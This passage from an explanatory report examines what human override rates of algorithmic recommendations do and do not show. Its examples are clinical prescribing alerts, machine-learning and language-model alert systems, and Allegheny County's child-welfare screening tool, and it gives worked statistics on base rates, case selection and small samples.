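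| 1% | 90 | 990 | 92% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 30% | 2,700 | 700 | 21% |

A ward with a 50% override rate therefore doesn't necessarily have more careful doctors than one with a 92% rate. It may just have more patients for whom the usual dose is dangerous. The alert's false alarm rate also matters. At a base rate of 1%, an alert that fired on only 1% of harmless orders would lower the perfect reviewer's override rate from 92% to 52%.

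*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example from a Seoul emergency department. Three clinicians checked 382 medication alerts against patients' records and judged that only 28 of them, or 7.3%, were relevant to the patient. Doctors who made no mistakes would therefore have overridden the other 354, or 92.7%. The department's doctors overrode 355, or 92.9%, which is almost the ideal rate, but these included 15 of the 28 relevant alerts. The alerts came from 20 types that doctors often overrode, so the percentages don't describe the hospital's alerts in general. The clinicians also agreed only moderately about which alerts were relevant.

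The base rate can also change how people behave. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, a pattern called the prevalence effect. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalyse an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average. Taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate, because most of them tended to make the same mistake.

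If people who check recommendations respond in the same way, they will catch a smaller share of errors as an algorithm improves and its errors become rarer. The override rate would then fall both because there are fewer errors and because reviewers miss a larger share of them. Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, where they raised the share of cancerous cells from 20% to 50% among the images on which people received feedback. People then missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images, where the share stayed at 20%. This complicates the use of planted errors to measure the catch rate, because a test with many planted errors may make reviewers more alert than usual.

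### Sending people only some of the cases

Many organisations ask people to review only the cases where the software is uncertain or the stakes are high. The override rate then describes only those cases, and it can depend more on the rule used to select them than on the reviewers.

Yorke (2026) tested one such rule in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of AI assurance in public services (not the paper on AI overseers with the same title). Yorke had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the instructions and settings. The rule flagged an output for human review if a confidence score fell below 0.99. Accuracy, meaning agreement with human coders, was between 68% and 70% for all eight versions, but the share of outputs flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

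In the default version, the rule flagged 36.0% of outputs. The model was right on 83.6% of the unflagged outputs and 69.6% of all outputs, which implies that it was right on only about 45% of the flagged ones. Nobody actually reviewed the outputs, but the figures show what a perfect reviewer's override rate would be:

| Outputs that the reviewer sees | Number of outputs | Override rate of a perfect reviewer |
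| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1,200 | 30% |
| Only flagged | 432 | 55% |
| Only unflagged | 768 | 16% |

A perfect reviewer of the flagged outputs would correct about 239 errors. Another 126 errors, about a third of the total, would never reach a person. The version with the fewest flags asked the model to reason step by step before answering. A reviewer would see about 11 of its outputs, and about 370 errors would go unseen. Yorke cautions that the score in that version may come from a point before the final answer, so it may not measure confidence in the answer. An agency that used that version could still say that people review every uncertain case.

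Selecting cases by their consequences can have an even larger effect. If 50 of 1,000 benefit applicants are ineligible, and the software makes the wrong recommendation for 10% of both eligible and ineligible applicants, it will recommend refusing 95 eligible and 45 ineligible people and paying everyone else. A perfect reviewer of all 1,000 recommendations would override 10%. If the agency sent only the refusals for review, the same reviewer would override 95 of 140, or 68%. The rate for recommendations to pay would be 0.6%. So when reviewers override refusals far more often than approvals, as the caseworkers did in the council example, the reason may simply be that a larger share of the refusals are wrong.

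The selection may also affect how well people review. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) studies systems that learn which cases to decide themselves and which to pass to a person. When the training data contained much more of one category than another, the mix of cases passed to people changed. Participants were then less accurate on whichever category made up most of their cases, which is the opposite of the prevalence effect. The researchers suggest that people who have given the same answer many times in a row feel that a different one is due, though they don't consider the evidence conclusive. Because these findings conflict, a catch rate measured on one mix of cases may not hold for another.

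An agency that reviews only some cases should publish its override rate along with the selection rule and the share of cases it selects. It also needs to check a random sample of the cases it doesn't review, since the override rate contains no information about them.

### Small numbers

A reviewer with no overrides in 50 cases may have had nothing to correct. If the algorithm's error rate is 2% and errors occur independently, the chance that all 50 recommendations were right is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. At an error rate of 10%, it is only 0.5%. The reviewer may also have missed every error that occurred. At the 10% rate, a reviewer who catches half of the errors and never overrides a correct recommendation will override 5% of recommendations on average, but still has a 0.95⁵⁰, or 8%, chance of overriding none in 50 cases.

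| Error rate (e) | Chance that none of 50 recommendations was wrong | Chance of zero overrides for a reviewer who catches half of the errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 36% | 61% |
| 5% | 8% | 28% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 8% |

A reviewer who accepts everything will always have zero overrides. At an error rate of 10%, zero overrides in 50 cases is therefore 13 times as likely from such a reviewer as from one who catches half of the errors, which is fairly strong evidence. At an error rate of 2%, it is only 1.7 times as likely, which is hardly evidence at all. It would then take about 300 cases before the better reviewer had less than a 5% chance of showing no overrides.

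Singling out the reviewer with the lowest override rate in a large team is also risky. If 10% of cases contain an error and each of 20 reviewers has a 50% chance of catching any given error, there is an 80% chance that at least one reviewer will have no overrides in 50 cases.

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If analysts repeatedly drew new samples and calculated a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. People often misread this as a 95% chance that any particular interval contains it. The usual formula for n cases is r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). As Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, this formula fails when r is zero, because the square root is then zero too and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if 50 cases had proved that the reviewer would never override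 anything. Even in simulations with 100 cases, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which most statistical software can calculate:

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Overrides | Observed rate | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7% |
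| 1 of 50 | 2% | −2% to 6% | 0.4% to 10% |
| 5 of 50 | 10% | 2% to 18% | 4% to 21% |
| 50 of 500 | 10% | 7% to 13% | 8% to 13% |

With 50 cases, the intervals for a reviewer who overrode nothing and one who overrode 10% overlap. The intervals also assume that cases are independent. Ten recommendations about the same household contain less information than ten about different households, so when a log has many cases from the same households, the uncertainty is larger than the intervals show.

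An analyst comparing a whole team can calculate how much individual rates would vary by chance alone. Each of the ten caseworkers at the council handled 80 recommendations, and the overall override rate was 15%. If they all had the same underlying rate, about 95% of caseworkers would have override rates between 7% and 23%. The eight who overrode just under 9% are within that range, so there is little reason to question any of them individually. The two who overrode 40% are far outside it, either because they review differently or because they get different cases. An analyst can't determine which from this calculation.

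### Why random assignment helps

Random assignment can separate those two explanations. If a computer assigns files at random, every reviewer gets the same case mix on average, including any difficulty that nobody recorded. A difference in override rates that is too large to be due to chance must then come from the reviewers. But the mixes are equal only on average. If 30% of all files are hard, a reviewer with 50 files could by chance get as few as 9 hard ones or as many as 21.

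Assignment is often less random than it appears. Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, examine US immigration courts, which assign asylum cases to judges at random. Some judges may still be more likely to get certain kinds of case, such as those involving minors, and two judges who served in different years could never have received the same case. In 28.7% of cases, different judges held the first and last hearings. Auerbach and Sobel therefore attributed each result to the first judge, and compared that judge only with others who were due in court on the day of the first scheduled hearing. They didn't adjust for whether an applicant had a lawyer, because some applicants decided whether to get one after learning who their judge was. They found much smaller differences between judges than earlier studies reported.

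An office could compare its reviewers in the same way, using only files that either reviewer might have received, but narrower comparisons leave fewer cases. In an analysis of eviction cases in Philadelphia, *How Eviction Court Governs* (2026) found that grouping hearings more narrowly made judges' caseloads more alike. But one such design could use only 28.6% of the eligible cases, and the caseloads were still only moderately well balanced.

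Random assignment also doesn't show whether reviewers would agree about individual cases. Auerbach and Sobel note that two judges who each grant asylum half the time might agree on every case or on none. Two reviewers who each override 10% of recommendations could, if given the same files, override the same recommendations or entirely different ones. If the overrides were entirely different, the reviewers would disagree about 20% of the files. To find out, an office would have to give both reviewers some of the same files, without letting either see the other's decisions.

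## Override rates for clinical alerts

Doctors override most of the warnings that prescribing software shows them. When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares it with the patient's other drugs, allergies, age and test results, and interrupts the order with a warning if a rule matches. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the warning. Some systems prompt the doctor for a reason for the override, and "will monitor" is one of the most common.

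At Vanderbilt University Hospital in Tennessee, one alert covered drugs that can damage the kidneys or that the kidneys clear from the body. According to McCoy's dissertation, *Achieving Medication Safety During Acute Kidney Injury* (2010), the alert appeared when a patient on one of these drugs had a creatinine rise of 0.5 mg/dl in 24 hours. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood.

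This field has the most override data, partly because of American law. From 2009 the US government paid hospitals and practices to adopt electronic records, and it later required them to keep drug-interaction and allergy checks switched on. The share of hospitals with a certified system rose from 59% to 97% between 2013 and 2014, according to *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). These systems log warnings and responses automatically, so researchers can easily study large numbers of overrides. A 2019 study covered 3.1 million interaction warnings at ten American sites.

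Most American hospitals get their alert rules from a few vendors, and the software usually errs on the side of warning. "They don't want to miss anything, so they alert more often than needed," the informatics professor Dean Sittig said in *Did EP Decide Not to Follow Recommendation of Computer Decision Aid* (Kusterbeck, 2023). He put the override rate for most such systems at over 90%. Because harmful orders are rare, even doctors who made no mistakes would override most warnings from such a system.

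### The published ranges

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies published between 2000 and early 2019. The studies' average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and experts judged from 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate.

Other papers often quote the range of 46% to 96%, but its lower end is doubtful. That figure, 46.2%, comes from Nanji and colleagues' three-year study of inpatients at a 793-bed teaching hospital. In the review's breakdown of the study, clinicians overrode 81.9% of allergy warnings, 68.2% of interaction warnings and 51.9% of warnings about duplicate drugs. All three rates are above 46.2%, so they cannot average to it. Either the figure includes other kinds of warning that clinicians overrode much less often, or it is a mistake. The hospital also used an older system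 it had built itself, and AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) cautions that the results may therefore not apply to newer commercial software.

*Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, by Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, covers only drug interaction alerts. In 34 studies, override rates ranged from 55% to 98% in the United States and from 57% to 95% elsewhere. The studies lasted between four days and 46 months, and the smallest included 85 alerts.

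The 55% figure may also depend partly on how overrides were counted. Two of the 34 studies list exactly 24,849 warnings over 36 months at two outpatient sites in Massachusetts, so they almost certainly used the same log. One reports 14,966 overrides (60%) and the other 13,766 (55%). Villa Zapata and colleagues note that studies may define an override differently and question whether the override rate is the right measure of an alert system's quality.

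### How experts judge an override

To find out whether overrides were justified, researchers first write criteria for each type of warning, based on guidelines and earlier studies. Pharmacists, doctors or nurses then read the patients' records, compare each override with the criteria, and settle disagreements by discussion. For a dose warning, they might accept an override if the patient had already tolerated that dose.

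Researchers measure the experts' agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, kappa was very high, between 0.79 and 0.97. The teams had revised their criteria until everyone accepted them, so a high kappa shows that the experts applied the same rules consistently, but another team might have written different rules.

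Two studies of interaction warnings from 2009 to 2011 suggest that an appropriateness rate is hard to interpret without the criteria used to judge the overrides. In both, clinicians overrode about 60% of the warnings. Slight and colleagues judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate, with a kappa of 0.84, while Nanji and colleagues, in a separate study of outpatients, judged only 12% appropriate, with a kappa of 0.89. The studies probably drew on the same warnings. HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts* reports that interaction warnings made up 15.8% of the 157,483 alerts in Nanji's study, or about 24,900, and Villa Zapata and colleagues list 24,849 for Slight's.

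### Similar override rates, different merits

Comparisons within a single study are safer because one team used the same methods throughout. The table shows results that Poly and colleagues collected from the inpatient study, the outpatient study and a study of intensive care units in 2016–17. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that experts considered inappropriate, which assumes that the overrides they checked were typical.

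| Setting and type of warning | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 warnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inpatients: allergy | 81.9% | 96.5% | 3 |
| Inpatients: drug interaction | 68.2% | 62.0% | 26 |
| Inpatients: duplicate drug | 51.9% | 98.0% | 1 |
| Outpatients: allergy | 77.4% | 92.0% | 6 |
| Outpatients: patient's age | 79.0% | 39.0% | 48 |
| Outpatients: kidney function | 78.0% | 12.0% | 69 |
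| Intensive care: kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% | 12 |
| Intensive care: dose | 96.8% | 43.9% | 54 |
| Intensive care: older patients | 2.3% | 14.3% | 2 |

In the inpatient study, clinicians overrode allergy warnings more often than interaction warnings, but nearly all of the allergy overrides were justified and more than a third of the interaction overrides were unjustified. A safety officer who targeted the alert type with the highest override rate would therefore have chosen the wrong one. According to AHRQ PSNet, most overrides of kidney and age warnings at this hospital were inappropriate.

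The contrast is even clearer in the outpatient study. Clinicians overrode allergy, age and kidney warnings at rates within two percentage points of each other, but they inappropriately overrode 6 of every 100 allergy warnings, compared with 69 of every 100 kidney warnings.

A low override rate can also go with a low appropriateness rate. In intensive care, clinicians followed nearly all the warnings about drugs that are risky for older patients. Only 14.3% of their overrides were appropriate, but they overrode so few warnings that this amounted to 2 inappropriate overrides per 100 warnings.

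### Judging the alert and the response separately

An override can be wrong only if the warning deserved a response, so it helps to judge the warning first. McCoy, Waitman and colleagues (2012), in *A framework for evaluating the appropriateness of clinical decision support alerts*, proposed asking two questions about each alert: was it appropriate to show, and was the clinician's response appropriate? The answers give four categories:

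- A successful alert is an appropriate warning with an appropriate response.
- Non-adherence means that the clinician failed to respond properly to an appropriate warning.
- A justifiable override is one where the clinician rightly disregarded an inappropriate warning.
- An unintended adverse consequence occurs when an inappropriate warning leads to an inappropriate response, such as stopping a drug that the patient needs.

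A test of the framework covered 487 of Vanderbilt's kidney warnings. Kidney specialists judged 391 of the warnings appropriate and 82 of the responses inappropriate, according to HealthExec's *JAMIA: High alert overrides, low adherence hinder CDS success*. McCoy's dissertation, which covers the same number of warnings, reports that only 8 of the 82 inappropriate responses followed an inappropriate warning. By subtraction, the other 74 followed appropriate warnings, and the remaining 405 responses were appropriate, 317 of them to appropriate warnings and 88 to inappropriate ones.

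| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appropriate warning | 317 (successful alert) | 74 (non-adherence) | 391 |
| Inappropriate warning | 88 (justifiable override) | 8 (unintended adverse consequence) | 96 |
| Total | 405 | 82 | 487 |

Clinicians at first overrode 400 of these warnings, or 82%. The specialists considered 80% of the warnings appropriate and 83% of the responses acceptable, so the high override rate did not mean that the warnings were useless or the clinicians careless. At least 230 of the 400 overrides were among the successful alerts, since only 170 warnings fell into the other three categories.

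Many clinicians dismissed the warning and acted on it later. They changed or stopped 47% of the drugs within 24 hours, and eventually about 80%. Some of those changes would have happened without any warning, because doctors routinely adjust treatment. Still, an override often meant "not now", and a log that ends with the override would not include the later changes.

The dissertation also reports that clinicians chose to defer 67% of the same warnings at first and 37% in their final response. The 82% figure may be higher than 67% because it counts as overrides the times clinicians clicked a button to say the dose was already correct. The override rate for these warnings is therefore 82%, 67% or 37%, depending on which responses are counted, or about 20% if an override counts only when the clinician never changed or stopped the drug.

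The specialists found these judgments difficult. Before resolving their disagreements, they agreed on 85% of warnings and 78% of responses, with kappas of 0.46 and 0.37. The kappa for warnings is low despite 85% agreement because most warnings were appropriate, so the specialists would have agreed on about 72% by chance. McCoy attributes the disagreements to different training and risk tolerance, the lack of a standard for dosing these drugs when the kidneys are suddenly failing, and records that didn't explain the clinician's reasoning. Another pair of specialists could well have judged more or fewer than 82 responses inappropriate.

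Even so, the results are a good reason not to use override rates as a substitute for false-alarm rates. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) does this when evaluating a system that flags unusual treatment decisions. Between 25% and 66% of the system's alerts were correct, depending on the alert's strength. The paper finds that this compares well with older drug alerts, but it assumes that those alerts' override rates, 49% to 96%, were close to their false-alarm rates. At Vanderbilt, the same assumption would have put the false-alarm rate at 82% when it was actually 20%.

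The assumption is much closer to the truth in a study of kidney warnings at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates* reports that in 2017 and 2018 clinicians overrode all 37,100 warnings to change a dose and all 5,095 warnings to avoid a drug. Reviewers judged only 12.5% of the dose warnings appropriate, a false-alarm rate of 87.5%, and judged 90.5% of the overrides appropriate. Still, clinicians heeded none of the warnings when they appeared, not even the appropriate ones.

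### Alert fatigue

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, in which people see so many irrelevant warnings that they start dismissing relevant ones too. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become a habit, leading clinicians to overlook even warnings that could prevent harm. Singh and colleagues cite research that links fatigue to workload and repeated exposure, and other work showing that screen design affects override rates.

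Researchers rarely define alert fatigue precisely enough to measure it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues, in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of the term, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate.

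A high override rate doesn't show that fatigue is the cause. Ray and colleagues argue that tired clinicians would dismiss every type of warning at a similar rate. By that test, fatigue cannot fully explain the intensive care results, because clinicians overrode 97% of dose warnings but only 2% of warnings about older patients. In the outpatient study, the results for allergy, age and kidney warnings alone look more like fatigue. But the same clinicians overrode just 28.6% of duplicate-drug warnings, so they were evidently still paying attention to some warnings.

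The right remedy depends on why clinicians override warnings. If they are tired of irrelevant drug interaction warnings, a hospital should show fewer. If they underestimate how dangerous interactions are, showing fewer warnings could make things worse, and explaining the danger more clearly would help more.

Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after controlling for other influences. They stress that nobody has tested this measure yet. It improves on the override rate because it distinguishes good overrides from bad ones, but it could miss severe fatigue where most warnings are false. Suppose 100 of a ward's 1,000 monthly warnings are correct. In January, doctors heed 60 of the correct ones and override everything else, so 96% of their responses are appropriate. By June they dismiss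 every warning without reading it, and 90% of their responses are still appropriate. The measure falls by only six percentage points, although the doctors have gone from heeding 60% of the correct warnings to heeding none. A hospital that adopts the measure should therefore also calculate it for correct warnings alone.

### Harm after overrides

Only five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed examined patient harm, and all five reported more harm associated with inappropriate overrides. Villa Zapata and colleagues cite a study in which adverse drug events (injuries from a medicine) followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. Injuries can follow appropriate overrides because a drug can harm a patient even when prescribing it was the right decision.

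In a study by Edrees and colleagues (2020) of a newly installed commercial system, clinicians overrode nearly 96% of more than 16,000 drug interaction warnings. AHRQ PSNet's *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* reports that reviewers considered 45.4% of the overrides appropriate and found 5.1 adverse drug events per 100 overrides. Clinicians overrode 87% of the warnings about the most serious interactions, so the label "high priority" made only a modest difference.

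Other studies found little or no harm, but they may have been too small to detect it. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found no adverse drug events after 43 overrides of warnings about drugs that doctors should not combine. The 95% Wilson interval for zero events in 43 cases runs from 0% to about 8%, so this result is compatible with the rate Edrees and colleagues found. In the Boston study of kidney warnings, researchers identified five adverse drug events, four of them after inappropriate overrides.

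These comparisons don't prove that the overrides caused the harm. Very sick patients often need risky drugs and are also more likely to suffer complications. A better test would compare patients whose doctors saw the warnings with similar patients whose doctors did not. AHRQ concludes with moderate confidence that prescribing software with alerts reduces medication errors, and with low confidence that it prevents adverse drug events. A system with high override rates may therefore still do some good, because the few warnings that doctors heed may prevent serious mistakes. AHRQ also notes that researchers mostly measured the benefits and harms in different studies, which makes the net benefit hard to estimate.

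### Alerts from machine learning and language models

Newer systems learn from prescribing data instead of relying only on fixed rules, and some have lower override rates. MedGuard, a machine-learning system, checks whether a prescription fits the patient's recorded diagnoses. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, a study by MedGuard's developers, reports that the system raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions and that doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts, which implies an override rate of about 43%. The study compares this with a range of 46% to 96% for rule-based systems.

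That comparison somewhat favors MedGuard, because a doctor could accept an alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, without changing the drug. Accepting an ordinary interaction warning usually means changing or cancelling the prescription. For MedAware, another machine-learning system, only changes to the prescription counted as acceptance. Its alert rate was 0.4%, and doctors accepted 43% of the alerts and overrode 57%. Both systems warn rarely, which probably lowers their override rates, but neither result shows how many dangerous prescriptions went through without an alert.

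Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, tested a language-model assistant called AI Consult, which reviews a clinician's decisions during a visit and marks serious problems in red. If the clinician fixes the problem, the mark should turn yellow or green. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) explains that Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, or how often serious alerts remained unresolved. This is better than counting clicks because a clinician who dismisses an alert and then fixes the problem isn't counted as ignoring it. Penda's staff recognised that a high rate could mean that clinicians had not seen the alerts, had not read them, or had decided not to follow them.

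Penda also had a comparison group of clinicians whose decisions the software assessed in the background without showing them the results, so it could estimate how many problems would have stayed red anyway. In the first month, the share of problems that stayed red was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the alerts, so the alerts were changing very little. After Penda introduced measures including weekly coaching from colleagues, that share fell substantially. Penda could not have found the initial problem from an override rate alone, because an override rate includes no estimate of what clinicians would have done without the alert.

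### What a 90% override rate can be compared with

A hospital can reasonably compare its override rate with its own earlier rate for the same type of alert if the rules and the method of counting haven't changed. When Wong and colleagues compared a commercial alert system with the hospital's older one, the commercial system had much higher rates of both alerts and overrides. That difference doesn't show that the doctors became less diligent. Comparisons between hospitals also need to match the type of alert and the patients, and even then they are of little use unless someone has checked how many of the alerts were correct.

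The most useful benchmark for a single hospital's override rate is its share of false warnings. Doctors who made no mistakes would have overridden 92.7% of the warnings that Park and colleagues checked in a Seoul emergency department, so a 90% override rate there would be slightly too low. At Vanderbilt, where 20% of the warnings were inappropriate, a 90% rate would be far too high if every override were final.

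A 90% override rate would mean something different for benefits decisions, because the software makes a recommendation in every case. If the software were wrong 10% of the time, caseworkers who overrode 90% of its recommendations would be rejecting correct ones in at least 80% of cases. The rate could also mean that the software is wrong in most cases, and then the agency should not be using it. A prescribing system gives no warning for most orders. The Seoul department had 39,286 alerts for 374,133 medication orders, so if doctors overrode 90% of the alerts, they would be overriding the software in only about 9.5% of orders. That figure is more comparable to a benefits office's override rate, though it counts the absence of an alert as a recommendation to go ahead.

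## Override rates in child welfare screening

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to help decide which reports about children to investigate. Published figures for how often staff override its strongest recommendation range from 18% to 39%, although all come from the same office. A software fault also showed staff some wrong scores for more than two years, which let researchers test whether people override the algorithm more often when it is wrong.

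### How the screening tool works

When someone calls the county's hotline about a child, a call screener takes down the details, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse, but staff can decide whether to investigate reports of other risks, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use.

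The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help with these discretionary decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that the first version combined two models. One estimated the chance that the authorities would remove a child from home, and the other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again. Each model scored every child in the report from 1 to 20, and the screener saw only the highest score.

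If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the screen also showed a "mandatory screen-in" flag. Despite the name, the flag only made an investigation the default, and a supervisor could still approve closing the report. Overriding this default meant not investigating a family the tool rated as high-risk.

In November 2018 the county replaced the model and added a low-risk default, which is to close the report rather than investigate. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) reports that the high-risk default now applies to scores of 18 or more if any child is 16 or younger. The low-risk default first applied to scores of 10 or less where every child was at least 12. Since October 2019 it has covered scores of up to 12 where every child is at least 7. Supervisors can override both defaults. Overriding the low-risk one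 means investigating a family whose report would otherwise be closed.

### Published override rates for the high-risk default

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported in a 2024 research summary that supervisors overrode "about a quarter" of mandatory flags. The summary attributes the figure to a 2018 study by Chouldechova and colleagues but gives no period or unit. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated 66% of flagged cases, and so overrode 34%. A follow-up study, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022), reports a rate that works out at 37%. A footnote in the department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives a "concurrence rate" of 61%, or 39% overridden. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's figures for the newer high-risk default imply a rate of 18%.

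| Source | Period | What it counts | Override rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), citing the 2018 study | Not stated | Not stated | About 25% |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | August 2016 to December 2017 | Cases with a score where staff had a choice | 34% |
| Cheng and Chouldechova | December 2016 to July 2018 | 1,494 flagged reports where staff had a choice | 37% |
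| Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) | December 2016 to November 2018 | Flagged reports, no exclusions stated | 39% |
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | From October 2019 | Children in each cluster of reports, including families with open cases | 18% |

De-Arteaga and colleagues excluded the 7.5% of reports that had no score, the 19% that the law required the county to investigate, and then 19% of the remainder, which concerned families already under investigation. That left 11,802 reports with 27,575 entries for individual children. The researchers do not state whether the 66% refers to reports or to children.

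The rates of 34%, 37% and 39% cover periods that each end later than the one before. The increase from 37% to 39% is more likely due to the two analyses including different reports than to a gradual rise in overrides. Both periods start in December 2016, and one is only four months longer than the other. If the number of flags per month was steady, staff would have had to override about half of the flags in those four months to raise the average from 37% to 39%.

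Families with open cases are one possible source of the difference. Cheng and Chouldechova excluded them, while the county's footnote lists no exclusions. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince report that until September 2017 staff usually closed new reports about these families, which would look like overriding the flag. After that, staff usually opened at least a scaled-down investigation, which would look like following it. Including these families could therefore raise or lower the override rate, depending on the months covered.

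The gap between "about a quarter" and 34% is harder to explain. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, who reported the 34% figure, later reanalysed the same 17 months in a paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They found that staff had investigated 77% of the cases that should have been flagged under the tool's rules, and that the rate was about the same whether or not the flag appeared. That implies staff overrode 22% to 26% of the flags they saw, which is consistent with "about a quarter".

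The reanalysis also has a higher investigation rate for all reports, 57% instead of about 45%. Leaving out more reports cannot explain this, because the second dataset is smaller (10,946 reports) but contains more investigated reports, about 6,200 compared with about 5,300 in the first dataset if the 45% refers to reports. The two papers must differ in how they count cases or in what they treat as an investigation, and neither explains the difference.

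The 18% rate isn't comparable with any of the earlier figures. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince grouped reports less than about two weeks apart into "episodes", counted every child in each episode, and treated an episode as investigated if staff investigated any report in it. They also included families with open cases, and the county had investigated almost all new reports about these families since July 2019. These families made up about 15% of the total. If they made up the same share of high-risk children, and staff investigated all of them, leaving them out would raise the override rate from 18% to 21%. The period also includes the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

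### What happened before and after the defaults

In the same evaluation, staff overrode the two defaults at similar rates. They declined to investigate 928 of 5,113 high-risk entries (18%) and investigated 339 of 1,741 low-risk ones (19%). Because there were more high-risk entries, about three quarters of the overrides were decisions not to investigate.

Neither rate measures how much the defaults changed decisions, because staff would have agreed with many of them anyway. Before the county had any tool, staff investigated 51% of the children whom the newer model would have rated high-risk, which is equivalent to a 49% override rate. For low-risk children, the equivalent rate was 31%. Both rates fell after the county introduced the defaults, although other policies changed too.

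Later outcomes provide some evidence on whether the high-risk overrides were safe. Within 180 days, the authorities removed from home 2.8% of the children in the 928 overridden entries, compared with 9.3% of the high-risk children whom staff had investigated. This suggests that supervisors tended to override the flag for children in less danger. But an investigation can lead to a removal, which would widen the gap. New reports followed at similar rates in the two groups, 36% and 40%.

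### The fault that displayed wrong scores

When collecting a family's records, the tool sometimes read a zero where the database held a real number or entry. The screen then showed a different score from the one the model should have produced, usually a lower one. The county fixed this in February 2019. Call screeners didn't know about the fault, but they could look up the correct records themselves.

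De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with scores recalculated from corrected data. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. If staff had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated the same share of cases with a given score, whether or not it was correct.

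The investigations tended to support these decisions. Of the investigated families with understated scores, investigators, who never see the score, accepted more than half for services, compared with 15% of the other families in the same range.

The flags showed a similar but weaker pattern. Staff declined to investigate 34% of all flagged cases, but 43% of those where the recalculated score did not justify a flag. This difference in override rates, unlike the 34% alone, is evidence that staff weren't just rejecting flags at random.

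The evidence is thin, though, because only 41 of 932 displayed flags in the reanalysis were wrong. If the first study had a similar number, the 95% Wilson interval for the 43% figure runs from about 29% to 58%, so staff may have been no better than chance at recognising wrong flags.

There is much more data on missing flags. By the recalculated scores, 2,849 reports in the reanalysis should have been flagged, but the fault hid the flag in 1,958 of them (69%). Staff investigated those 1,958 reports about as often as the ones where the flag appeared. The override rate for flags leaves these cases out, because staff could not override a flag they never saw. It therefore excludes the best evidence that staff used their own judgment.

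Fogliato and colleagues reached a less positive conclusion about how staff handled wrong flags than the first paper did. They compared wrongly flagged cases with similar unflagged cases. Staff seemed to investigate the flagged cases more often, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. The estimates are imprecise, but the researchers see a "tendency toward automation bias" when the flag appeared. This is compatible with the earlier result, because staff could have overridden wrong flags more often than right ones and still have investigated some families only because of a flag.

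### Other explanations for the results

In both papers, a flag is "wrong" if the recalculated score does not justify it. This standard measures whether the software applied its formula correctly, not whether a child was in danger. Suppose the tool displays a removal score of 19 when the correct score is 16, and the caller describes a toddler alone in a flat. The flag is wrong by this standard, but the county should still investigate.

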